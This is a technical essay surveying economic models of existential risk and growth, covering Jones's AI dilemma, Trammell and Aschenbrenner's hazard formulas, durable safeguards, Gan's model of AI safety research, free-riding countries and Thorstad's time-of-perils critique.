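With π = 0.01 and γ = 2, the stopping level is 1.01/0.01, or 101 times the consumption at which life is no better than death. At that level, another 1% advance in technology would add one part in 10,000 to people's well-being and carry a one in 10,000 chance of losing all of it. Reaching that level from a level of 2 requires technology to grow by a factor of 50.5. The cumulative risk along the way is 0.01 × ln 50.5, or about 0.039, so the chance of survival is about 96%. This growth takes about 196 years at 2% a year, and after that the risk is zero.

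If each advance were ten times as dangerous, the planner would stop at 11 advances. Cumulative risk would then be about 0.17, only four times as high, because society would take fewer risks.

In other words, society should stop once a year of life is worth 1/π years of consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to when society should stop developing artificial intelligence that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an online summary of that paper, gives the example of AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year. In that example, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 30 times annual consumption, compared with about 6 times in the United States now.

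### Logarithmic utility and below

Jones correctly states that growth also ends with logarithmic utility, even though well-being then has no upper limit. But the end is very far off. At γ = 1 the rule becomes log A = 1/π, so with π = 0.01 the planner stops at A = e^100. The table uses π = 0.01 and a starting level of 2 throughout.

| Curvature γ | Stopping level | Cumulative risk | Lasting survival |
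|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 0.039 | 96% |
| 1.5 | 2,601 | 0.072 | 93% |
| 1.1 | about 26 billion | 0.23 | 79% |
| 1 | about 3 × 10^43 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.5 | never stops | infinite | 0 |

At 2% growth, the society with logarithmic utility would keep taking risks for nearly 5,000 years. Its chance of survival stays close to 37% however small π is. If each advance became ten times safer, the planner would continue for ten times as many doublings, which would cancel the gain in safety.

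Under state risk with constant elasticity, extinction was certain with logarithmic utility because the value of life did not rise quickly enough to keep pushing the hazard down forever. In the roulette model, the value of life only has to exceed 1/π once, however slowly it rises, because society then stops developing new technologies and the hazard is zero.

With γ = 0.5, a year of life is never worth more than two years of consumption, so its value never reaches 1/π. In Jones's 2013 draft, growth therefore continues forever, provided research raises consumption by enough relative to the chance of disaster. The 2010 draft adds that if the disaster is extinction, it will eventually happen with probability one. At 2% growth the hazard would be a constant 0.02% a year, which leaves a 14% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

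According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's summary of Jones's result, catastrophe is avoidable only if γ is at least 1. The exception is when π is larger than 1 − γ, because the planner then stops even if γ is below 1. But at γ = 0.5, this would require a doubling of technology to carry a chance of extinction above 29%.

### When the pace matters

In the roulette model the speed of progress makes no difference to the risk of getting from one level to another. To relax this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard as

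δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ

where Ȧ is the amount by which technology rises per year, and ζ is the percentage by which the hazard rises when that pace rises by 1%. Jones's model has α = −1 and ζ = 1. With α = 0 and ζ = 1, each extra unit of technology carries the same risk, so each doubling is twice as dangerous as the one before. For δ̄ = 0.01 and γ = 2, the planner would then stop at about 10.5.

When ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the hazard but halves the time that society faces it, so the risk of a given advance doesn't change. When ζ is 0.5, quadrupling the pace only doubles the hazard, and society faces it for a quarter of the time, so the advance becomes half as risky. When ζ is 2, society can halve the risk of an advance by advancing at half the pace.

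This is why, without safety spending, a complete halt is optimal only at ζ = 1. There each advance adds a fixed amount of risk, which a rich enough society won't accept. With ζ below 1, society can make the risk from an advance as low as it likes by moving in a fast enough burst, so some further advance is always worth making. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that no path is then optimal, because a bigger and faster jump is always better than a smaller one. With ζ above 1, society can lower the risk from each advance by going slowly, so it should slow down but never stop.

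The slow case can still allow lasting survival, though the paper doesn't work this out. Suppose growth can't exceed 2% a year and the hazard is 0.5 times the square of the growth rate, or 0.02% a year at 2% growth. With γ = 2, the planner would let growth slow once technology passed a level of about 50. Technology would then rise by roughly one unit a year forever, the hazard would fall in proportion to 1/t², and the total risk from then on would be only about 1%.

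As long as all risk is step risk, a complete halt is the safest choice, because society never makes the later draws from the urn. A slower society still makes every draw, only later, so slowing down does not give part of the same protection. Waiting adds no safety at ζ = 1, and at ζ = 0.5 halving the pace makes each advance about 41% riskier.

### Paying to make each advance safer

Jones acknowledges that the roulette model leaves out research that makes the world safer. The same 2013 draft includes such research in a richer model, which Aschenbrenner later built on. In that model, concern for safety can slow consumption growth, for instance from 4% to 1% a year, but never ends it.

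Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring in safety by multiplying the hazard by x^β, where x is again the consumption share:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

They return to technology that grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does, so the planner can't halt it. Because Ȧ is then proportional to A, the hazard is proportional to A^(α+ζ) · x^β. This is the earlier state-risk formula with α + ζ in place of α. Survival without consumption falling to zero now requires β to be above α + ζ. If it is, and γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially at the rate

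(β − α − ζ)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) · g

Jones's values make α + ζ equal to zero. With β = 2, γ = 2 and ρ = g = 2%, the hazard eventually falls by 1.3% a year. If π is 0.01, the planner starts spending on safety when technology reaches about 51, and cumulative risk, counted from a technology level of 2, is about 0.047. The chance of lasting survival is about 95%, almost the same as for the society that stopped at 101, even though this one never stops developing new technologies.

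Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that once safety spending is possible, a planner who can choose the pace of progress would not halt it completely for any ζ above zero. For ζ below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 in this example, a fast enough burst of progress is always better than halting, because society can briefly give up most of its consumption to protect itself against many new technologies at once. For instance, if β and ζ are both about 1, halving the risk from each of two experiments requires halving consumption for two periods if they run one after the other, but for only one period if they run at the same time.

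Once society has begun to spend on safety, the same threshold also determines whether a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk. The threshold falls as γ rises, because people with a high γ suffer more from each cut in consumption and so tighten safety less when progress speeds up. Before society begins to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if ζ is below 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this advantage of speed. The formula fits shared protection such as wastewater monitoring, but not equipment for individual laboratories. The argument against halting also assumes that progress can be as fast as the planner likes. If it can't exceed 2% a year, the planner in the example does halt, at a level of about 120 instead of 101. At a level of 10,000, only growth above roughly 50% a year would be better than halting. These figures are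 not in the paper but follow from its equations.

### When existing technology is dangerous too

Halting progress ends step risk but not state risk. Take Jones's society again, without safety spending, and with π = 0.01, γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2%. Suppose it also faces a state hazard of 0.1% a year at a technology level of 2, and that each doubling of technology halves this hazard. Progress now also reduces state risk, so the planner goes slightly further and stops at a technology level of 111. The state hazard is then about 0.0018% a year. Society has an 84% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, but it is certain to die out eventually.

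Continued growth of 2% a year wouldn't save humanity, because every year it would add another 0.02% of step risk, the risk that comes with each new technology. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if progress, or the safety spending it pays for, reduces both kinds of risk.

Suppose it does, and that the state hazard is 0.1% a year today and the step hazard is 0.025% a year at 2% growth. Suppose also that the step hazard is proportional to the square of the growth rate (ζ = 2), and that each 1% advance in technology lowers both hazards by 0.2%. Cumulative risk then depends on the growth rate as follows.

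| Growth rate | Total state risk | Total step risk | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% a year | 5 | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| 1% a year | 0.5 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 2% a year | 0.25 | 0.06 | 73% |
| 4% a year | 0.125 | 0.125 | 78% |
| 8% a year | 0.06 | 0.25 | 73% |

Without state risk, a halt would be safest, followed by the slowest growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the abstract of their December 2025 version that the existing literature studies such settings, where stagnation is perfectly safe. Adding state risk makes a halt the worst choice in the table. Very fast growth is dangerous too, because the step hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the same version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the safest growth rate stays above zero and add that this effect can keep it finite.

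The safest rate may be above zero but still very low. In this example it is proportional to the square root of the state hazard, so if the state hazard were a thousandth as large, the safest rate would be about 0.13% a year, far below the usual growth in rich countries. Whether a society should speed up or slow down therefore depends on how large its state risk is compared with its step risk, and on how sharply step risk rises with the pace.

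## Safeguards that last, wear out or share a weakness

In most of the models discussed so far, safety spending protects people only in the year they pay for it, but some protection lasts longer. Dismantling a missile reduces the danger until someone builds another, and a discovery about how pathogens spread can help for centuries. If protection accumulates, even a society whose wealth never grows may be able to keep lowering its hazard.

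Let S be the stock of protection that society has built, measured by what it cost. The calculations about this stock that come before the pollution models are new and don't come from a published paper.

### Steady spending, with and without wear

Suppose technology never changes and society adds the same amount s to the stock every year, so that S = s·t after t years. If each extra unit of stock lowers the hazard by the same proportion, the hazard is

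δ₀·e^(−kS) = δ₀·e^(−kst)

The hazard falls exponentially, and the area under its curve, the cumulative risk, is δ₀/(ks), where δ₀ is the starting hazard. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and the programme halves it every century, ks is 0.0069 and cumulative risk is about 0.14. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then 87%, even without economic growth.

Protection may instead have stronger diminishing returns, with a hazard of δ₀·(1 + S)^(−μ). As in Aschenbrenner's draft, μ is roughly the percentage by which the hazard falls when protection rises by 1%. With steady spending, the hazard falls like t^(−μ), so society can last only if μ is above 1. If society adds one unit of protection per century, its chance of lasting survival is 90% at μ = 2. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is 63% at μ = 1 and 16% at μ = 0.5, but in both cases it is certain to die out eventually.

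Most safeguards also wear out. Shelters decay, stockpiled vaccines expire and experts retire. If the stock S loses a fraction d each year, then under steady spending it stops growing once the yearly loss, d·S, equals the yearly addition, s. The stock then stays at s/d, and the hazard stays at δ₀·e^(−ks/d). With wear of 1% a year, the programme that would have halved the hazard every century halves it only once, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. With wear of 0.1% a year, it halves the hazard ten times, to about one in a million a year. Either way, lasting survival is impossible unless spending keeps rising.

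Spending can rise very slowly, though. The hazard falls like 1/t² if the stock grows like (2/k)·ln t, so the cost of upkeep only has to grow with the logarithm of time.

### When a planner stops building

Steady spending is an assumption, and a planner may not want to continue it. Suppose income is constant, protection never wears out, and the planner is considering one last unit of it. That unit costs u′, the value of an extra unit of consumption. It lowers the hazard by k·δ in every later year. If the planner then stops building, the value of the future is u/(ρ + δ), and lowering the hazard by k·δ raises this value by k·δ·u/(ρ + δ)². Building therefore stops when

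k·δ·u/(ρ + δ)² = u′

Let c be yearly consumption, and suppose a year of life is worth five years' consumption, so that u = 5·c·u′. Substituting this and cancelling u′ gives

5·k·c·δ = (ρ + δ)²

Now let k·c = 1, so spending a full year's consumption on protection cuts the hazard by 63%. With ρ = 0.02, the equation becomes 5δ = (0.02 + δ)², which gives δ ≈ 0.00008. The planner therefore stops building when the hazard is about 0.008% a year. Reducing the hazard from 0.1% to that level costs a total of about two and a half years' consumption, spread over time.

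If the risk of extinction stays at 0.008% a year, society has a 45% chance of surviving another 10,000 years and no chance of surviving forever. Society could afford to reduce the risk further, but the planner doesn't think the reduction is worth the cost. A more patient planner would accept much less risk, because the risk that remains is roughly proportional to the square of the discount rate ρ. The remaining risk is still above zero for any positive ρ.

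If protection wears out at rate d, the last unit of protection is worth less, and the right-hand side of the equation becomes (ρ + δ)(ρ + δ + d). The table shows the hazard at which the planner stops adding protection, leaving out the small effect of upkeep on consumption.

| Protection | Stopping point, ρ = 2% | Stopping point, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Society must buy it again every year | 0.5% a year | 0.25% a year |
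| Wears out at 10% a year | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Wears out at 2% a year | 0.016% | 0.006% |
| Never wears out | 0.008% | 0.002% |

A planner facing a 0.1% hazard would buy none of the protection in the first row but would spend years' worth of consumption on the protection in the last row.

Growth removes the stopping point. Suppose consumption grows at rate g and the planner considers buying a unit of durable protection now instead of next year. Buying now makes this year safer, which is worth k·δ·v, where v is again the value of the future. Waiting also has advantages. The planner discounts a later cost, may not be there to pay it, and will find it easier to pay because people will be richer. Together these are worth (ρ + δ + γg)·u′, so the planner keeps building until

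δ = (ρ + δ + γg)·u′/(k·v)

As people get richer, u′ falls towards zero and v does not, so the hazard falls towards zero. With g = 2%, it eventually falls by 3% a year at γ = 1.5 and by 2% a year at γ = 0.5. These are the rates for yearly protection with a fixed price per halving, but durable protection is cheaper to maintain. At γ = 1.5, the planner only has to spend about 3% of today's consumption every year, however rich society becomes, or 5% if technology also raises the danger by 2% a year. If protection wears out, upkeep rises by a fixed amount each year, but its share of a growing economy still falls towards zero.

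At first, growth makes the planner less careful. With γ = 1.5 and the other values as before, a planner who expects 2% growth initially tolerates a hazard of about 0.018%, more than twice the level at which the planner without growth stops. After about 25 years, the growing society is safer than the one without growth. If technology adds no new danger, the growing society's total risk from the start is only about 0.6%.

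### What the pollution models found

Environmental economists had already studied a planner who controls a stock that determines the chance of disaster. This stock is usually pollution, which raises that chance, so the planner gives up consumption to keep pollution low.

*Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) models pollution, such as radioactive waste, that causes a catastrophe when it exceeds a critical level. That level varies at random from moment to moment, so even a constant amount of pollution carries a continuing risk. The catastrophe is temporary, because pollution can fall again. Cropper finds that the planner may be able to settle at one pollution level, at any of several, or at none. Several are possible because, beyond some point, each extra unit of pollution adds less risk than the one before. A badly polluted society may then gain little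 from cleaning up slightly, and its best policy depends on how much pollution it starts with.

In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) assume that the catastrophe is irreversible and that more pollution never lowers its risk. Tsur and Zemel (2012) review this literature in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* and explain that when random events can trigger the disaster, managers can influence the risk but may be unable to eliminate it.

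The risk a planner accepts can be large. In *The management of fragile resources*, Tsur and Zemel (2015) derive a general condition for the level at which the planner should hold the stock. The stopping rule above is the special case in which the stock protects people and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. In one of their numerical examples, the discount rate is 3%, γ is 2, and a catastrophe permanently cuts consumption to 5% of normal income. Spending everything on pollution control would eventually reduce the hazard to 0.4% a year, but the planner accepts 9.4%. If the catastrophe also carries a one-off penalty equal to about three times the value of a risk-free future, the planner accepts 2.65%.

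In *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), Tsur and Zemel assume that the critical pollution level is fixed but unknown. Any level that society has already reached without disaster must then be safe, so the only risk, called step risk, comes from pollution climbing to a new high. The planner can reduce the hazard to exactly zero by preventing any further rise in pollution, and for a range of starting levels, holding pollution steady is the best policy. Lasting survival is therefore possible without economic growth. If the threshold instead varies randomly, a hazard remains at any pollution level that could exceed it.

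Patience doesn't always prevent the disaster, even when the threshold is fixed. In a second model, Cropper considers a society that lives on a resource of unknown size and loses everything when it runs out. With a discount rate of zero, the best plan is to extract slowly at first and then faster and faster until the resource is gone.

Growth affects pollution much as it affects durable safeguards. In *Endogenous discounting and climate policy*, Tsur and Zemel (2008) find that in a growing economy greenhouse gas emissions should end at a finite date, so that the risk of abrupt climate change vanishes in the long run. They explain in their review that a richer society has more to lose and can more easily afford clean substitutes. If the remaining pollution then decays at a constant rate and the hazard is proportional to it, cumulative risk is finite.

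### Copies that fail together

The exponential formula δ₀·e^(−kS) suits safeguards that fail independently, like the backup copies that Sandberg and Armstrong study. Sandberg and Armstrong also calculate how fast the number of copies must grow.

Suppose each copy dies with probability p in a given period, and the entity adds one copy whenever the elapsed time grows by a factor of a. The chance that every copy dies in period t is then t raised to the power ln p/ln a. The sum of these chances over all periods is finite only if a is less than 1/p.

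For example, if p is 10% a year, the entity must add each new copy before its age has grown tenfold since the last one. Adding one at every fivefold increase is enough, and takes only about nine copies after a million years and thirteen after a billion. Adding one only at every twentyfold increase makes extinction certain. If a copy's yearly risk falls like 1/t, a single backup is enough, since the chance of losing both in the same year falls like 1/t².

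Some overlap between the copies does little harm. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fixed fraction of the copies always live or die together, so that they count as one. If that fraction is 90%, the entity needs roughly ten times as many copies, but their number still only needs to grow logarithmically. The required number becomes demanding only if adding the protection of one more independent copy means multiplying the whole population.

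A cause that can destroy every copy at once is much worse. Suppose that each year, each copy has a 10% chance of dying, and a shared cause has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them all. With five copies, the chance that they all die separately in a year is also 1 in 100,000. A sixth copy cuts the total risk by almost half, but with ten copies, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which more copies can't reduce. With any number of copies, the entity has at most a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever, unless the shared risk falls fast enough.

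Sandberg and Armstrong think shared causes will dominate in practice. Some come from the protective system itself, such as a fault in the process that detects and replaces dead copies. The entity can duplicate that process, and then duplicate whatever repairs the duplicates, but outside causes that affect everything will still limit what it can achieve.

A shared flaw also rules out lasting survival in the earlier model of safeguards on each unit of consumption. Suppose a common flaw defeats every safeguard on a unit in 1% of cases, however many safeguards there are. As technology advances, society can make other failures as rare as it likes, but the hazard can't fall below 1% of its unprotected level. With the simulation's values, that minimum is 0.0000012·C, where C is consumption.

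This is the case in which technology can't offset the danger of extra consumption. The planner chooses the level of C that maximises u(C)/(0.02 + 0.0000012·C), which is about 430, or 48 times today's consumption. Consumption then stops growing and the hazard stays at about 0.05% a year. Society therefore has about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years, whereas it might last forever without the flaw, which affects one case in a hundred.

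### Safety knowledge for AI

Gan applies the idea of durable protection to a short period of rapid AI development. The stock S is now safety knowledge, such as methods for testing AI systems and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. This knowledge multiplies the hazard of every later system by e^(−S). A company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. Nobody knows how productive the safety research will be.

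A regulator wants to promise that the hazard of catastrophe will never exceed about 4.9% a month and that no stage of development will arrive more than twelve months late. At full speed, development takes 18 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after eleven days on average. That hazard is about 57 times the limit, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times.

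In Gan's main scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of such research, and it has 30 months in total before the deadline. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The company spends the first year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Customers get nothing until development is complete. At that minimum productivity, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% if the company develops at full speed and productivity equals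 the assumed value.

Gan stresses that these numbers are outputs of a scenario and not estimates. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause would lower this figure to 40%, which is also the group's judgment. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median probabilities of the danger are only 5 to 10%. The main version of the model leaves out hazards after the development period, so the 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe does not measure the chance of lasting survival.

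The policy relies on early knowledge remaining useful for later systems. In Gan's model, knowledge can lose value as AI becomes more capable, not simply as time passes. A twelve-month pause for safety research at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge remains useful, but by only 44 points if half of it is lost over the whole development period.

Waiting to study more advanced systems is better only under certain conditions. If research on the final system is three times as productive as research on the first, and no knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is still at the start. If half the knowledge is also lost, it is better to pause after about nine months of development, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 48 percentage points instead of 45. A shared flaw would be harder to overcome. If safety research had no effect on just 2% of the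 final system's hazard, that 2% would exceed the regulator's limit no matter when the company paused.

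## When decision-makers undervalue survival

Most of the results so far assume a planner who weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's survival. Real governments may be more impatient than this planner, or may ignore how their safety spending benefits other countries. Under constant elasticity with γ above 1, either fault can make lasting survival much less likely, but neither makes it impossible unless the fault keeps getting worse.

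The examples again use the simulation's values: ρ = g = 2%, α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, with the present at year 75.

### Patience compared with wealth

When γ is above 1, the discount rate ρ affects how high the hazard is and when it starts to fall, but not whether it tends to zero.

In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a permanent cut in ρ with a permanent jump in technology. Long after safety spending has begun, halving ρ multiplies the hazard by 2^(−β/(β+γ−1)), or 0.57 in the example. Doubling technology, and with it the wealth people could consume, multiplies it by 0.87. To lower the hazard as much as halving ρ does, technology would have to rise sixteenfold, which takes 139 years at 2% growth.

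The two changes have equal effects when γ = 2 + α/(β − α), which is 3 here. When γ is higher, doubling technology has the larger effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that even temporary stagnation can do long-term harm similar to that of a permanent loss of concern for the future.

Before safety spending begins, a jump in technology lets society skip some years of hazard, so it achieves little when the hazard is still low. Doubling technology in year 0 would have removed only about 0.012 from cumulative risk, while doubling it today would remove about 0.05. Halving ρ would remove about 0.18 on either date, because it has no effect until the planner starts to spend on safety, which would happen around year 78 instead of year 100. These figures come from solving the simulation's equations again and are not in the paper.

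### Why the discount rate can't be zero

Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, argue on ethical grounds for a low rate of time preference. But if the rate is exactly zero, the planner's objective can't be used to rank policies that give society different chances of lasting forever. At γ = 1.5, for example, a rich society's yearly well-being approaches 2. With a 1% chance of lasting forever, expected well-being never falls below about 0.02 a year, so the total over endless time is infinite. The total is also infinite with a 90% chance, so the better policy doesn't score higher.

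The planner could instead add up well-being until some very distant date. If that date were distant enough, the policy with the higher chance of lasting survival would rank higher, however much consumption it sacrificed at the start. But no policy would be best, because society could always make survival slightly more likely by giving up slightly more consumption now.

A tiny positive ρ avoids the problem, and natural extinction risk makes ρ positive even without impatience. If ρ consisted only of a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the hazard at late dates would be about 1/2,500 of its level at ρ = 2%.

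Growiec and Prettner run into a similar problem with growing populations. If each generation counts in full and the population grows by 1% a year, the expected total is finite only if the chance of extinction is at least about 1% a year. They note that other reasons for discounting would probably keep the total finite.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner ask how people's patience changes when they learn that extinction is more likely than they thought. In their model, people discount the future only because humanity faces a constant chance of extinction each year and each person faces a constant chance of dying.

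Suppose the yearly chance of dying is 2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. A purely selfish person discounts at about 2.1% a year, because either kind of death would end that person's consumption. The head of a family that replaces everyone who dies discounts at only 0.1%, because only extinction would end the family. If both come to believe that the extinction risk is 0.2%, the selfish person's rate rises to about 2.2%, while the family's rate doubles. The family then gives well-being a century from now 82% of its full weight, down from 90%. Bad news about extinction therefore raises discount rates proportionally most among people who care most about their descendants.

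Growiec and Prettner argue that greater impatience weakens the motive for prevention, but their argument is informal because nobody in this model can change the extinction risk. Whether the argument holds depends on what prevention does.

If population and consumption are constant, the future is worth 1,000 years of well-being at an annual extinction risk of 0.1% and 500 years at 0.2%. A programme that lowers this year's risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth a tenth of a year in the safer world and a twentieth in the more dangerous one, as the paradox suggests. A programme that removes a tenth of this year's risk is worth a tenth of a year in both, because it removes twice as much risk in the dangerous world, where the future is worth half as much. If people also discount the future for other reasons, the second programme is worth more in the dangerous world than in the safer one.

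The paradox therefore applies to prevention that removes a fixed amount of risk, and to projects that pay off only after a long delay, when a doomed society may no longer exist. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. Their companion paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), reaches a conclusion that sounds almost opposite, that even a low probability of catastrophe from AI justifies substantial spending on safety.

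### Countries that count only their own people

Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries and each causes a tenth of the hazard. A country that consumes less to reduce the hazard bears the whole cost, but nine-tenths of the benefit goes to people in other countries. If it ignores the benefit to them, it sets its policy as though survival were worth a tenth of its true value.

If decision-makers value survival at a tenth of its worth, v/10 replaces v in the planner's rule. The hazard at late dates is then 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as high, but it still falls by 0.4% a year because the undervaluation is the same at every stage of growth. Society therefore reaches a given low level of risk about 460 years later.

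The table compares changes that take effect today. The survival figures count from the present and, apart from the first row, are new calculations.

| Change | Hazard at late dates | Safety spending begins | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | year 100 | 65% |
| Technology doubles | × 0.87 | at once | 69% |
| ρ halves | × 0.57 | about year 78 | 78% |
| Decision-makers count half the value of survival | × 1.7 | about year 123 | 49% |
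| Decision-makers count a tenth | × 6.3 | about year 180 | 11% |

In the last row, the hazard peaks at about 0.9% a year, five times the peak in the simulation. The probability of lasting survival is still above zero, but most societies of this kind would perish.

In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Trammell suggested comparing the benefits of international coordination with those of faster growth and greater patience. If the ten countries in this example began to act as one, the hazard at late dates would fall by 84%. To get the same reduction without coordination, they would need ten thousand times the technology, or a discount rate of 0.2% instead of 2%.

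The outcome is worse if the fraction that decision-makers count keeps shrinking. This could happen if more and more countries, companies or small groups became able to cause a catastrophe, each with a smaller stake in the whole. If the fraction shrinks at a rate f, the hazard changes at the yearly rate

(β·f − (β − α)(γ − 1)g)/(β + γ − 1)

When f is 0.25% a year, the hazard still falls, but by 0.2% a year instead of 0.4%. When f is 0.5%, the fraction halves every 139 years, the hazard stops falling, and extinction is certain. When f is above 0.5%, the hazard rises even though people are getting richer and giving up a growing share of what they could consume.

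Trammell and Aschenbrenner also limit their conclusions to cases where policy balances consumption against safety, or eventually will. They say that slowing technology could lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure were severe and lasting enough. The ten countries never balance the two correctly, yet their hazard still vanishes. In this model, lasting survival is therefore possible if the policy failure stays constant, but not if it compounds.

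A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft doubted that underinvestment alone would overturn its main results, and worried more about competition between states. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) models rival teams and finds that they may invest less in safety than a social planner would. But if racing raises consumption, the rivals eventually stop racing once they are rich enough. A leader far ahead of the others may also be able to invest in the socially best level of safety and still win.

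### Thorstad and the time of perils

How much humanity gains by surviving the next century depends partly on whether it is in a time of perils, a temporary period of high risk. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model in which every century carries the same risk and has the same value. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries. Halving this century's risk raises that to only four and a half, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century.

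In a time of perils, the gain can be far larger than half a century. If society could remove all human-caused risk for the next hundred years of the simulation, its chance of lasting survival, and so of an indefinitely long future, would rise from 65% to about 76%.

Thorstad asks for a strong version of the hypothesis. According to *Summary*, the dangerous period must last less than 50 centuries, and the risk afterwards must stay below 1% per century. The simulation meets both conditions, since its hazard drops below 1% per century around year 760.

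Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model answers Thorstad's main objection to the 2020 version, which is that technology, rather than consumption, drives the worst risks. His example is bioterrorism, which becomes easier as people get better at synthesising and distributing biological materials. In the 2024 model, restrictions on the sale of synthetic DNA would count as safety spending because they reduce consumption.

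But this answer works only if restraint can always control the danger. Thorstad also doubts that shifting more labour into safety would be enough, and gives the example of asteroids. Present technology can reduce that risk only a little. Reducing it further would require the ability to deflect asteroids, but miners and armies would probably use that ability too, which might make a collision more likely. In the 2024 formula, by contrast, safety spending never raises the risk, and β exceeds α by assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that survival is possible if restraint works this well, but their result gives no reason to believe that it does.

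Wei Dai, a commenter on *Summary*, finds it hard to see what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly all the technology there is, new inventions will no longer surprise it, and it can build defences against every known danger. He allows two exceptions. One is a threat that no amount of spending can defend against. The other is a threat whose defence is so expensive that nobody will pay for it on everyone's behalf, which is free-riding like that of the ten countries. He puts the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

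People can also take the time of perils seriously without being sure of it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving a billion years. Someone who gives the simulation only a one in ten chance of being right should still put the probability of lasting survival at 6.5% or more.

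According to the same reply, even a constant risk might be much lower than Stern's 0.1% a year, since the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests that Stern exaggerated it at least tenfold. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is 0.01%. The chance of surviving forever is still zero at either rate.

### A planner who gives up nearly everything

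Thorstad's last objection is that societies may not do what is best for them, even if the model correctly describes what that is. Under constant elasticity, the best policy is so extreme that it is hard to imagine any government imposing it. In the simulation, the consumption share falls to 2.5% by year 400 and to about one part in 55,000 by year 1,000.

The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because most of it is output that society never produces. People in year 1,000 still consume nearly 2,000 times as much as people do today, and they would gain little from consuming more. If everyone in year 400 consumed all they could, consumption would rise fortyfold, but well-being would rise by only about 8% and the hazard would rise to about 72% a year.

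The temptation is stronger for a small country. If one country abandoned all restraint in year 400 while the others stayed careful, it would add only its own share of that hazard. A country that considered only its own people would gain from this if its share were below about 0.2%, or about 17 million people today. If many small countries reasoned this way, the other countries' restraint would not protect them.

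Survival also depends on how much consumption people are willing to give up. Suppose they follow the simulation's policy but never give up more than 90% of potential consumption. They reach that limit around year 286, when the hazard is about 0.07% a year. From then on the hazard grows by 2% a year along with technology, so extinction is eventually certain. Society has a 37% chance of lasting another 167 years after reaching the limit.

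Other hazard formulas require less spending on safety, but in many of them safety's share still approaches 100%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove this for γ above 1 in every case their theorems cover, unless new technology by itself lowers the hazard fast enough. If each unit of consumption had independent safeguards that each failed half the time, people in year 1,000 would consume about 2% of what they could. That is over a thousand times the share they would consume under constant elasticity. Limiting safety's share to 90% would eventually be too little to protect that society too, because its safeguards per unit would stop increasing while its technology kept growing. The limit would do no harm if each halving of the hazard cost a fixed amount, since safety would then take a shrinking share of a growing economy.

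## What is known about how far spending lowers the risk

β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when people consume 1% less. It largely determines whether a rich society must eventually give up nearly all of its potential consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β at 2 in their simulation. In an appendix they also try to estimate it and get about 87, but that figure depends on a judgment about a spending programme that nobody has carried out.

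### Where the figure of 87 comes from

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list measures the United States could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, such as developing prototype vaccines, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They judge that the whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. They base the 1.85% on Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in each decade.

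Taking 0.1 points off 1.85% leaves 94.6% of the risk. To find the share of consumption this costs, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from world consumption of $72.5 trillion a year. With 2% growth and a 5% interest rate, ten years of it are worth about $626 trillion today. The $400 billion is 0.064% of that, so people keep 99.936% of their consumption, and

β = ln 0.946 / ln 0.99936 ≈ 87

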